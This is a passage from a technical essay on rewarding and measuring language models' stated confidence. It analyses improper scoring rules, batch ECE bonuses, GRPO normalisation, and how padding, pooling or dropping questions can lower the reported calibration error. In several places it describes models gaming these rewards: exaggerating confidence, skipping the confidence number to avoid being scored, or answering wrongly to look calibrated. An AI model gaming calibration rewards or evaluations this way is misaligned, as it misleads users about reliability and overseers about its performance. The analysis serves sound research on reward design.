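This reward is an absolute distance, so the best report is the median of T. Suppose the group is large, so that its accuracy is p, and the model cannot tell its right responses to a question from its wrong ones. At p = 0.7, T is 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 with probability 0.7 and 0.35 with probability 0.3, so the median is 0.85. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected reward of −(0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35) = −0.21, while a report of 0.85 has −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. At p = 0.3, the best report is 0.15, the likelier value of T. In general, the best report is (1 + p)/2 when p is above 0.5 and p/2 when p is below 0.5, so in either case it is not between 0.25 and 0.75.

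The exaggeration is slightly milder with the groups of eight that Ma and colleagues used. The table gives the best report for several true probabilities, again for a model that cannot tell its right responses from its wrong ones.

| True probability | Own correctness only (λ = 0) | Even mix, large group | Even mix, group of 8 | Group accuracy only (λ = 1), group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
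| 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

With group accuracy alone, the best report is within about 0.05 of the truth in each row. But the target is then the same for every response to a question, so the model has no reason to report more confidence in a response that looks sound than in one that looks doubtful. The even mix does give it a reason, but only a coarse one. Suppose half of all responses to a question are right, and the model can see that this one has a 0.9 probability of being right. The best report is 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 if that probability were 0.6, because the reward only distinguishes probabilities above 0.5 from those below it.

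Squaring the distance from T would remove the exaggeration. The best report would then be the mean of T, which is p when the model cannot tell its responses apart. When it can, the mean lies halfway between the accuracy on the question and the probability that this response is correct, or 0.7 in the example with 0.5 and 0.9. To get 0.9, the developer has to drop the group's accuracy from the target, which makes the reward the Brier score.

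Ma and colleagues state a theorem that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the optimal predictor's average confidence on a question equals the model's accuracy on that question. The absolute distance is not strictly proper, so the theorem does not apply to the reward in the same paper. Tan and colleagues make the same objection, listing DCPO among the methods that don't satisfy proper scoring. Ma and colleagues' proof assumes only that the loss is lowest when c equals the outcome. |c − y| has that property, but at p = 0.7 its expected value is still lowest at c = 1. The theorem's conclusion is also weak because it constrains only the average. At p = 0.7, a model that reported 1 on a random seven of ten responses and 0 on the other three would satisfy it.

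### What training with the mix achieved

The results are nevertheless good. Ma and colleagues trained the open language model Qwen3-8B for about 120 steps on math problems. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. In their tests, adding a Brier reward to the correctness reward had lowered accuracy, so they applied the correctness reward only to the answer tokens and the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens.

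Averaged over five sets of competition and textbook problems, the ECE of the model's stated confidences was 0.435 before training and 0.128 after training with the even mix. It was 0.209 with group accuracy as the only target and 0.138 with the response's own correctness as the only target. Separating the two rewards mattered more than the choice of target. Without the separation, ECE was 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8 to 57.3 percent. Training the confidences on responses that the current model had not sampled gave an ECE of 0.223 and an accuracy of 56.3 percent.

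Small differences among these figures deserve little weight. Ma and colleagues also report a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it cannot be larger than ECE. Yet for the group-accuracy version it is 0.229 and ECE is 0.209, so the two numbers must come from different bins or samples.

They also trained with five values of λ. The second column below gives the ECE of a model that always makes the best report under the reward, assuming that groups are large, the model cannot tell its responses apart, and the questions' true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other two columns are measurements.

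| Weight on group accuracy (λ) | ECE of the best reports | Measured ECE | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.138 | 58.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.130 | 59.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.128 | 60.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.167 | 61.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.209 | 60.5% |

The agreement at λ = 0.5 is a coincidence. Going down the table, the reward comes steadily closer to rewarding honesty, but the measured error barely changes at first and then rises, so the version closest to rewarding honesty has the highest error.

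Most of the calibration error of the model trained on group accuracy comes from hard questions. On MATH-500, it gets 91 percent right with an ECE of only 0.038, so its average confidence is near 0.9. On the 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it gets 30 percent right with an ECE of 0.433. Nearly all of that error is overconfidence, so its average confidence must be around 0.7. Accuracy fell by 61 points between the two sets, but confidence fell by only about 20. Ma and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of a response-level signal, which would let the model make finer distinctions. That is plausible, but their figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the model learned roughly how accurate it was on the training problems and carried this over to harder ones.

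### Why the measured error falls anyway

An improper reward can lower ECE because the model starts out so badly calibrated. Suppose a model reports 0.95 for an answer with a probability of 0.3, a gap of 0.65. The best report under −|c − y| is 0, with a gap of 0.3, and under the even mix it is 0.15, with a gap of 0.15. Both are large improvements, though neither is honest. The same holds for whole sets of questions. If training had driven Qwen3-8B to the best reports for λ = 0, its ECE would have been about 0.25, judging by the second column of the table, compared with 0.435 at the start. Extreme reports do better still on very easy or very hard sets. The λ = 0 version is right 28 percent of the time on the AIME problems of 2025, so it would have an ECE of 0.28 there if it always reported 0. Its measured ECE was 0.141.

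Training also tends to stop before it reaches the best report. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that GRPO learns only from confidence values that the model samples during training. A model that almost always reports between 0.8 and 1 produces few reports of 0.1 for the reward to reinforce. Ma and colleagues describe the confidences after training with the mix as balanced and continuous, although the best reports for a large group include none between 0.25 and 0.75. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the mix. It answers 5 percent of the AIME 2024 problems correctly, so the best reports would be close to 0, but its ECE there is 0.367. Its reports must therefore average more than 0.3. Either training ended early or what the model learned did not carry over to such hard problems.

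If training stops early, the direction in which a reward pushes the report matters more than the value the report would eventually reach. For an overconfident model on a hard question, every reward discussed here that compares c with the response's own outcome pushes the report down. A Brier reward, which is strictly proper, reached an average ECE of 0.139 in the same comparison, nearly the same as the 0.138 for the absolute gap. Ma and colleagues observed that confidences trained with the Brier reward clustered at extreme values, which the Brier score itself does not encourage. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation produces overconfident probabilities, which may explain the clustering.

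Some of the decline does not come from confidence rewards. GRPO with a reward for correctness alone raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 46.4 to 57.4 percent and lowered the ECE of its stated confidences from 0.435 to 0.372. When an overconfident model answers more questions correctly, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks even if its reported confidences stay the same. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this effect and introduced the positive calibration error partly because of it.

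Finally, the errors that the mix encourages can cancel inside a bin. Consider questions that the model answers correctly 70 percent of the time. On some of them it cannot tell whether its response is right, and on others it can tell that the response is right. Under the mix, the best report is 0.85 in both cases, although the true probabilities are 0.7 and 1. If the two kinds of response are equally common, 85 percent of the answers in the bin are right, so the bin adds nothing to ECE even though every report in it is off by 0.15. The mean Brier score is 0.128, compared with 0.105 for honest reports.

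## Check a bonus paid for a whole batch

After each batch of N answers, the training program can compute the batch's ECE and add the same bonus, −ECE, to the reward of every episode in the batch. The developer then needs no rule for dividing the calibration error among episodes, and the bonus directly measures what the developer wants to improve.

No published training run appears to have given a language model this bonus, so the figures below are calculations, not measurements. The nearest proposal is in an appendix of *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), which suggests that the model's ECE should not exceed a reference model's by more than a fixed margin during training. The usual way to enforce such a limit is to add a penalty whose weight grows while the model violates it, which amounts to a batch bonus. Unlike the bonus discussed here, though, the proposal measures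 ECE on a separate set of factual questions at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

### One report's influence on the bonus

A report's marginal effect on its bin is at most |c − y|/N, which is never more than 1/N. A report that switches bins changes two bins' totals, so it can change the bonus by almost 2/N.

Suppose a model reports 0.8 for all 256 answers in a batch, but only 70 percent are right. The ECE is about 0.10. With the two bins used earlier, lowering one report to 0.7 raises the bonus by 0.1/256, or about 0.0004. The bonus also varies from batch to batch, because the accuracy on 256 answers depends on which questions came up and on luck. The standard deviation of the bonus is 0.029, about 73 times the gain from lowering that one report.

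Training can find a small effect in noise by repetition, but this takes many more responses. Separating the average bonus after a 0.8 from the average bonus after a 0.7 by one standard error takes about 84 × N responses, which is 21,500 here. The Brier reward needs about 2,200 at any batch size. A larger batch gives a better estimate of ECE but a worse reward, because one report's influence shrinks as 1/N while the noise shrinks only as 1/√N.

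A bonus paid for a whole batch gives no training signal under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the rollout group's average reward from each response's reward, which cancels any bonus that all members of the group receive equally. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a special case of a result about rewards that depend on the whole group. The paper also in effect tests it, by training a nine-billion-parameter model to pick one of four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus when the two responses in a group differed. Since both responses always received the same bonus, it should have had no effect. With the bonus weighted at 0, 1 or 5, GRPO put all the probability on the best option every time.

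Gao and colleagues propose a remedy, Team-GRPO, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward, multiplied by the group's size. They prove that this gives an unbiased training signal for any reward that treats the other members of the group alike. If the reward is a bonus of −ECE, the credit is a leave-one-out share with its sign reversed. This credit would let the bonus influence training, so it matters which reports earn the highest bonus.

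### Why a constant report earns more

As noted earlier, replacing all reports with their average never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes, so it never lowers the bonus. The proof is short. Write S_b for the total signed gap in bin b, c̄ for the average report and ȳ for the share of right answers. The absolute values of several numbers always add up to at least the absolute value of their sum, which is the triangle inequality. Therefore

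N × ECE = sum over bins of |S_b| ≥ |sum over bins of S_b| = N × |c̄ − ȳ|

The right-hand side is N times the error of a model that reports c̄ for every answer, since its reports all fall in one bin and have the same total gap as the original reports. The two sides are equal only if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident.

Hartline and colleagues prove the same inequality for several other calibration measures, including the smooth calibration error, which has no bins and changes only gradually as reports change. For two answers with true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, its expected value is 0.234 for honest reports and 0.188 for reporting 0.5 for both. Replacing ECE with a more stable measure therefore does not remove the incentive.

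They also give an extreme example, which goes back to Qiao and Valiant. Each answer's true probability is drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE is computed without bins, so it pools only identical reports. An honest model almost never reports the same number twice, so each report is compared only with its own outcome. The gap between them is at least 1/3 and averages 0.48, so the model's error stays near 0.48 at any batch size. A model that always reports 0.5 has an error of about 0.025 on 256 answers, and its error shrinks as the batch grows. A model that always reports 0.6 is miscalibrated, but its error is only about 0.10.

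Binning makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it. The next table assumes ten equal bins and questions whose true probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The middle row shows a model whose only information is whether an answer is more likely right than wrong, and which reports 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly.

| Way of reporting | Expected ECE, 256 answers | Expected ECE, 10,000 answers | Mean Brier score |
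|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.062 | 0.010 | 0.167 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.188 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.250 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration errors here come entirely from sampling noise, which is largest for the model that spreads its reports over the most bins. Ranking the models by expected ECE reverses their ranking by Brier score.

The theorem doesn't fully cover a model that answers one question at a time, because the theorem's constant is the average of the batch's own reports, which such a model can't know. A constant chosen in advance has a slightly higher error, because some batches contain more easy questions than others. In the table, this raises the constant model's error from 0.020 to 0.025. Honest reports would beat that with a single bin, where their error would be 0.020, but with two bins their error is already 0.029.

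Training could take a model from honest reports to a constant one by merging bins one pair at a time, since each merger raises the expected bonus slightly. If the model replaces only its reports between 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.5, two bins become one, calibration stays perfect, and the expected ECE falls from 0.062 to 0.058. The model can then merge the next pair. The bonus does discourage moving every report halfway towards 0.5, because that makes the reports underconfident and raises the ECE above 0.12.

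### Bias in the estimated gradient

Training follows a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest, and estimates it from batches. For the Brier score, the gradient from a batch is correct on average, because the score of a data set is the average of the scores of its reports. ECE pools reports and then takes an absolute value, which noise makes too large on average. This is why the honest model has an ECE of 0.062 in the table instead of zero.

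The bonus also gives the wrong gradient for the reports. Suppose a bin receives 26 reports per batch that are 0.05 too high on average, for answers that are right about 70 percent of the time. The batch's accuracy in this bin has a standard deviation of 0.09, so in 29 percent of batches the bin looks underconfident and the bonus favours higher reports. On average, the push towards lower reports has only 42 percent of its full strength. When bins are already calibrated, the full-data error is at its minimum, but the batch error can still fall if reports move to fuller bins. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise in the gradient but doesn't remove this bias.

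Researchers who train classifiers on calibration error have the same difficulty. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, note that calibration error is often poorly estimated from small batches. They require a trainable loss to have a batch gradient that equals the full-data gradient on average. They say that two published versions of ECE with softened bin boundaries don't meet this condition, while a third, which uses kernel density estimates instead of bins, does. Their own loss compares a classifier's behaviour on two data sets. To make it trainable, they carry running estimates of each bin's averages from batch to batch, so that the loss becomes a sum over single examples.

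A language-model developer could borrow the running estimates and compute the bonus from the last 10,000 answers. That would reduce the noise in the sign of S, but it would only bring the reward closer to the full-data ECE, which is also zero for the constant model.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Comparing responses within a rollout group can also distort a reward that is sound on its own. GRPO computes a response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes this as the typical way to train on a Brier reward for confidence.

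Bereket and Leskovec tested how the division affects probability reports. The model estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event and receives the same logarithmic reward as in *Rewarding Doubt*. In their first experiment, 10,000 artificial questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model chose one of 99 possible reports from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a given gene's activity with CRISPR would strongly affect a cell, using results from laboratory screens. They tested GRPO with the division, GRPO without it, RLOO, and PPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

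| Training method | ECE, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | ECE, CRISPR data | Accuracy, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

The accuracies are nearly identical, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong. The CRISPR comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward. GRPO's validation reward began to fall early, but they took its checkpoint from the same late step to see where it would end up. On the artificial data, it ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below 0.5.

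The cause is that all responses to a question share one outcome, while the size of the reward differences depends on what that outcome is. Suppose the group's reports lie close to c, with a small standard deviation s. If the event happens, the rewards log c have a standard deviation of about s/c. If it doesn't, the rewards log(1 − c) have one of about s/(1 − c). Without the division, the slope of the expected reward is, as before,

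p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c)

The division multiplies the first term by c/s and the second by (1 − c)/s, and leaves

(2p − 1)/s

This slope no longer depends on the report c. Apart from the factor 1/s, it is the slope of the reward −|c − y|, which pushes reports to 0 or 1. The Brier score gives the same result because its slopes, 2(1 − c) and 2c, cancel in the same way. The measured ECE is consistent with this. If true probabilities were spread evenly, reports of 0.99 would be right 75 percent of the time, a gap of 0.24.

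The calculation applies only to reports that lie close together. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages directly and found that the division does almost no harm while a model still spreads its reports evenly over the whole range. Once the reports gather around a true probability of 0.7, GRPO overrates the higher ones, which moves the group upwards and increases the error. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern in the advantages for a Brier reward, although they trained models only on the logarithmic reward.

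*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. In a large group, the division changes the training target for each outcome from its true probability to that probability divided by the standard deviation the rewards would have if the outcome occurred, rescaled so that the targets add up to 1. When one of two outcomes has a true probability of 0.7 and the reports are close to 0.7, its target becomes 0.84. With more outcomes, the change can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. Subtracting the average, by contrast, only multiplies the expected training signal by 1 − 1/G for a group of G responses. Ye and colleagues trained a forecasting agent that searches the news before it reports its probabilities, and found that the division worsened its probability scores but left its accuracy on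 the most likely outcome largely unchanged.

When a model reports confidence in its own answers, some responses in a group may be right and others wrong. Their rewards are still all divided by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each group counts. Suppose the reward is the usual one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, and the reports are around 0.7 and vary by about 0.05. If six of eight answers are right, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.61. If all eight are right, the rewards differ only because the reports do, and the standard deviation is 0.03. Division therefore magnifies the rewards in the second group 20 times as much. At a true probability of 0.7, only 6 percent of groups are unanimously right and practically none are unanimously wrong, but the unanimous groups supply more than half of the total weight and pull honest reports of 0.7 towards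 roughly 0.87.

The division does much less harm when the reward is only 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups it changes the objective on each question from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. Both are highest when the model solves every question, so the division only shifts effort towards very easy and very hard questions. The best value for a probability report, however, lies between 0 and 1, where changing the weights moves it.

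The simplest repair is to keep the subtraction and drop the division. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this for its Brier reward, on the grounds that division can amplify small differences in reward into extreme updates. Another approach is to add a reward that keeps reports away from 0 and 1. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a term proportional to 4c(1 − c), which is highest at 0.5. If this term has weight w relative to the Brier reward, the best report for a true probability p is (p + 2w)/(1 + 4w). With w = 0.1 and p = 0.9, that is 0.79. The added term stops the collapse, but an honest report generally no longer earns the highest reward, and the paper notes that the confidences rank answers somewhat less well.

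### Lost confidence targets

The same division explains a failure to train models that answer or abstain instead of stating a confidence. The user writes a target t into the prompt, for example 0.9. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If an answer is right with probability q, its expected reward is (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when q is above t. A model trained on this reward should therefore abstain more often as the target rises. In an earlier attempt, Wu and colleagues trained with GRPO on many targets at once, but the rate of wrong answers was the same whatever the target. They attributed this to noise from mixing targets.

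He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific reason. Most rollout groups contain only one or two different rewards. Suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong. A wrong answer gets −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the right answers have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73 in both cases. With two reward values, the advantages depend only on how many responses received each. The target affects them only when a group contains a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Such groups were rare from the start and became rarer during training.

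He and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few groups with high targets could then dominate an update. They therefore multiplied all rewards at a given target by (1 − t)^b, and raised b from 0 to 1 over the course of training. This factor is fixed by the prompt before any outcome is known, so it scales gains and losses alike and does not change the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. GRPO's division can change it, because the group's standard deviation depends on the outcomes.

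With these changes, one version of Qwen3-4B learned to follow the target. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19 percent of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49 percent at 0.9, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68 to 81 percent. At the 0.9 target, accuracy was still below the 90 percent the user asked for. A reproduction of the earlier method showed almost no change.

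### Rewards for agreement

Some methods use the group itself as the measure of confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object that stated confidences vary even between responses with the same meaning. They train the model so that its right answers to a question agree with one another and its wrong answers don't. Afterwards, anyone can sample several answers and read confidence from how much they agree. The reward for one response is

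Q + λ × (share of the other responses that agree with it, if it is right; share that disagree, if it is wrong)

Here Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight λ starts below 1 and ends above 1.

If one response in a group of eight is right and the other seven are wrong in seven different ways, the right response agrees with none of the others and earns 1 + λ × 0 = 1. Each wrong response also disagrees with all the others, and earns λ. When λ is greater than 1, the only right response gets the lowest reward in the group, and GRPO makes it less likely. With λ = 1.5, right responses earn less than wrong ones that all differ whenever three or fewer of the eight are right. The fault is in the reward, so dropping the division or the subtraction would not change the order of the rewards.

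If the seven wrong responses all gave the same answer, each would receive only λ/7 and the right one would score higher. But the reward trains wrong answers to differ from one another, which leads towards the case where the right answer scores lower. Calibration error doesn't reveal the problem either. Yu and colleagues compute a confidence of 1/8 from eight different answers, and one answer in eight is right, so the group looks perfectly calibrated.

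Yu and colleagues prove that the agreement term alone doesn't reward changing a wrong answer to a right one, so they add Q. They raise λ late in training, assuming that right answers will be common by then. That assumption probably fails for many questions in HotpotQA, which they trained on, because the three trained models ended with accuracies between 24 and 30 percent there. All three were less accurate on it than the same models trained on correctness alone. The Llama model reached 27.0 percent instead of 30.8, and the other two were about one point lower. Any second objective could cause a loss of that size, so the figures don't prove that the problem with a lone right answer caused it.

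Calibration improved substantially, with average ECE over four sets of questions falling from 0.173 to 0.108 for the Llama model and from 0.259 to 0.111 for the Qwen model. The confidence measured here is computed from several sampled answers to each question, so every answer to a question has the same confidence, whether it is right or wrong.

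## Check which questions were scored

Like a batch bonus, any calibration error that a developer publishes after training depends on which questions were scored. It can change nearly sixfold between question sets for the same model. Ma and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems, and its average ECE of 0.435 is the unweighted mean of the five values below. AMC stands for the American Mathematics Competitions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

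| Question set | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 0.115 | 0.566 |
| AMC 2023 | 61.8% | 0.370 | 0.567 |
| AMC 2024 | 43.3% | 0.492 | 0.627 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8% | 0.534 | 0.674 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.3% | 0.665 | 0.612 |

ECE rises in every row as accuracy falls. It is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence was at most 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.85 on AIME 2025. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, the actual means were close to these limits, and confidence fell by only about 10 points between the two sets while accuracy fell by about 64. The model's reports separated right answers from wrong ones least well on MATH-500, the set with the lowest ECE. ECE is low there because the model almost always reports high confidence and is right on most of these problems.

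Pooling questions from different benchmarks hides the difference between their errors. With the same bins, the ECE of a pool is never higher than the size-weighted average of its parts' errors, again by the triangle inequality. A pool of 90 percent MATH-500 problems and 10 percent AIME 2025 problems therefore has an ECE of at most 0.9 × 0.115 + 0.1 × 0.665 = 0.17. By publishing this figure instead of 0.665, a developer would cut the reported error by about three quarters without any training. The choice of average can have the same effect unintentionally. MATH-500 has 500 problems and each year's AIME has 30, so pooling MATH-500 with both AIME sets gives an ECE of at most 0.167, while the plain mean of the three errors is 0.438.

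Calibration error also varies with the question set in programming. The same untrained model had an ECE of 0.077 on HumanEval+, where it solves 90 percent of the tasks, and 0.482 on LiveCodeBench v5, where it solves 23 percent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy over a whole question set. On LifeEval, which has four levels of difficulty, overconfidence rose with difficulty because the models didn't lower their reported confidence enough on harder questions.

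ECE does not always rise with question difficulty. The uncalibrated grader that Park and colleagues tested on solutions by the small model Llama-3.2-1B had an ECE of 0.279 on MATH-500 problems and 0.236 on the harder AIME problems. Comparisons that change both the model and the questions are hard to interpret. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), ECE ranges from 0.018 for Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2025. The Qwen models averaged 0.275 and the Llama models 0.565, so part of that range comes from the model.

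### Padding with questions the model is sure of

Adding questions can reduce the ECE to zero, as a small invented example shows. A model has a 0.6 probability of answering each of ten questions correctly. It reports 0.8 every time and gets six right, so the signed gaps between report and outcome add up to 8 − 6 = +2, and the ECE is 0.20. The evaluator then adds ten questions that the model is certain to answer correctly, and the model reports 0.8 on these too. Each added report has a gap of −0.2, so together they cancel the original +2 and the ECE falls to zero.

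All twenty reports are misleading. The first ten should be 0.6, and a user who trusts them will see twice as many wrong answers as expected. The other ten should be 1, and a user may check these answers unnecessarily.

Cancelling a total gap of S takes S/(1 − c) sure answers, where c is the confidence reported on each. For a gap of +2, that is 10 answers at 0.8 or 20 at 0.9. The added questions cancel the gap only if the model is underconfident on them. If it honestly reports 1, they fall into another bin and cancel nothing, but they still lower the ECE by raising N. Ten of them would halve it to 0.10, and 190 would bring it to 0.01.

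Padding also lowers the mean Brier score, from 0.28 for the first ten reports to 0.16 for all twenty, so mean Brier scores from different question sets are no more comparable than ECE values. But padding doesn't change the Brier reward for any single report. Each of the first ten reports still has an expected loss 0.04 higher than an honest report of 0.6 would have. Each added report has a loss of 0.04, while an honest report of 1 would have none.

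Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* that a predictor which always reports high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. If a model always reports 0.95, its ECE is 0.05 on questions it answers correctly 90 percent of the time and 0.75 on questions it answers correctly 20 percent of the time. The version of Qwen3-8B that Ma and colleagues trained on correctness alone comes close to this case. On MATH-500 it was right 88 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.105, slightly better than before training. But its AUROC was 0.475, so its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

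### Groups whose errors cancel

Errors can also cancel between groups that nobody added on purpose. For example, a model might always report 0.7 on multiple-choice questions, but be right 50 percent of the time when it picks A and 90 percent when it picks D. If half of its answers are A and half are D, 70 percent are right and the ECE is zero, although the report is 0.2 too high for A and 0.2 too low for D.

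Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four open models whose confidence had become unreliable after training on human preferences. For two of the calibrated models, the separate plots for options A to D still departed from the diagonal in different ways. When Xiao and colleagues merged the four plots into one, the biases cancelled and the calibration looked good. They treat the merged plots as evidence for their methods.

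Their tables fit the same explanation. The first of their two methods reduced error by 65 to 88 percent, depending on the model, when all chosen answers were pooled regardless of letter. It reduced *classwise* error by only 8 to 40 percent. Classwise error is computed for each option separately and then averaged, so errors on different options can't cancel. The comparison isn't exact, because classwise error also counts the probabilities of options the model didn't choose.

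Errors cancel only if the model is underconfident on at least one group of questions. If it is overconfident on all of them, pooling can still hide a large error by averaging it with smaller ones. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions from many languages and cultures, and most were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they reported more than 90 percent confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, had an ECE of 0.391. The lowest value that the paper discusses is 0.341, for GPT-5.2. The paper describes this as reasonable calibration, but it is reasonable only compared with the other models. If an evaluator mixed such questions into a much larger set of familiar ones, they would barely affect the pooled error.

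### Declining to answer

If a model may decline questions, ECE usually covers only the ones it answers. Suppose a model reports 0.9 on every question and gets 90 percent of the first half right but only 30 percent of the second half. Its ECE is 0.30. If it declines the second half, its ECE is zero.

This can be a real improvement, since users are better off without those answers. But ECE doesn't measure coverage, the share of questions the model answers. A model that answers one question in a hundred can have the same ECE as one that answers them all. Declining also lets a model avoid learning to report low confidence on the second half, where an honest model would.

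A reward based on ECE can even favour answering questions that the model would do better to decline. In the padding example, these are the ten questions it has a 0.6 probability of answering correctly. Declining them would leave only the ten sure answers reported at 0.8, and the ECE would rise from 0 back to 0.20.

To decline the right questions, a model needs confidence that ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, and it can also lose this ability on hard question sets. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) studies systems that look up medical literature only when the model's confidence is low. Without any lookup, the model answered 80.8 percent of one set of medical questions correctly, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.891. On a second set, it got 72.2 percent right, with an AUROC of 0.781. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, it got 14.8 percent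 right, with an AUROC of 0.506. That accuracy was above the 10 percent expected from random guessing, but the model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers tried to correct the confidences on MedXpertQA, but the best correction raised the AUROC by only 0.001. They conclude that the signal was absent, not just on the wrong scale. Pooling alone therefore does not explain why this model's results change between sets.

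### Deliberate, learned and accidental selection

Dropping questions after seeing the results can bias the ECE even if every dropped question looks flawed. If a model reports 0.8 confidence on 100 answers and 60 are right, the ECE is 0.20. Suppose the developer then reviews the 40 wrong answers, finds 25 questions with ambiguous wording or a doubtful answer key, and drops them. Now 60 of 75 answers are right, or 80 percent, so the ECE is zero. The bias arises because nobody reviewed the 60 questions the model got right, some of which may be just as ambiguous.

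Training can change which of a model's responses are scored, even if nobody intended it. The model doesn't choose its questions, but if the evaluation program skips responses without a readable confidence, the model can learn to avoid being scored by leaving the number out. Ma and colleagues prevent this by penalizing responses that don't follow the required format.

A model also controls its share of right answers, because it writes the answers. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on a loss with two parts, one for knowledge of the subject and one that pulls confidence towards the accuracy of its bin. They used supervised training rather than a reward for sampled responses, but their results show what happens as the weight on calibration grows. The values are averages over the four models.

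| Weight on the calibration loss | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.102 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.156 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 78% |
| 1.8 | 0.041 | 43% |
| Calibration loss only | 0.005 | 26% |

The very low calibration errors occur only when accuracy collapses. Adding the calibration loss with a weight of 1 reduces the error, but most of the reduction comes from Vicuna-7B, whose accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent. With the calibration loss alone, the models were practically guessing among four options. Guessing at random and reporting 0.25 confidence is perfectly calibrated, so the loss gave the models no incentive to stay accurate. In the extreme case, a model would deliberately answer wrongly.

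Benchmark designers also select questions, for reasons that have nothing to do with calibration. Wang and colleagues tested confidence on three sets of claims to be judged true or false. They removed SciFact's scientific claims that were labelled as lacking enough evidence, because they needed a true-or-false label for each claim. This excluded claims for which uncertainty would have been the natural response. They kept only the hardest kind of claim from HoVER, whose claims require several pieces of evidence. GPT-4o's stated confidences had an ECE of 0.371 on SciFact, 0.196 on a set of general-knowledge claims and 0.400 on HoVER.

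The choice of questions can reverse a comparison between models. On SciFact, the much smaller Mistral-7B looks better calibrated than GPT-4o, with an ECE of 0.266, but on the general-knowledge claims it looks far worse, with an ECE of 0.455.

### Questions kept because models failed them

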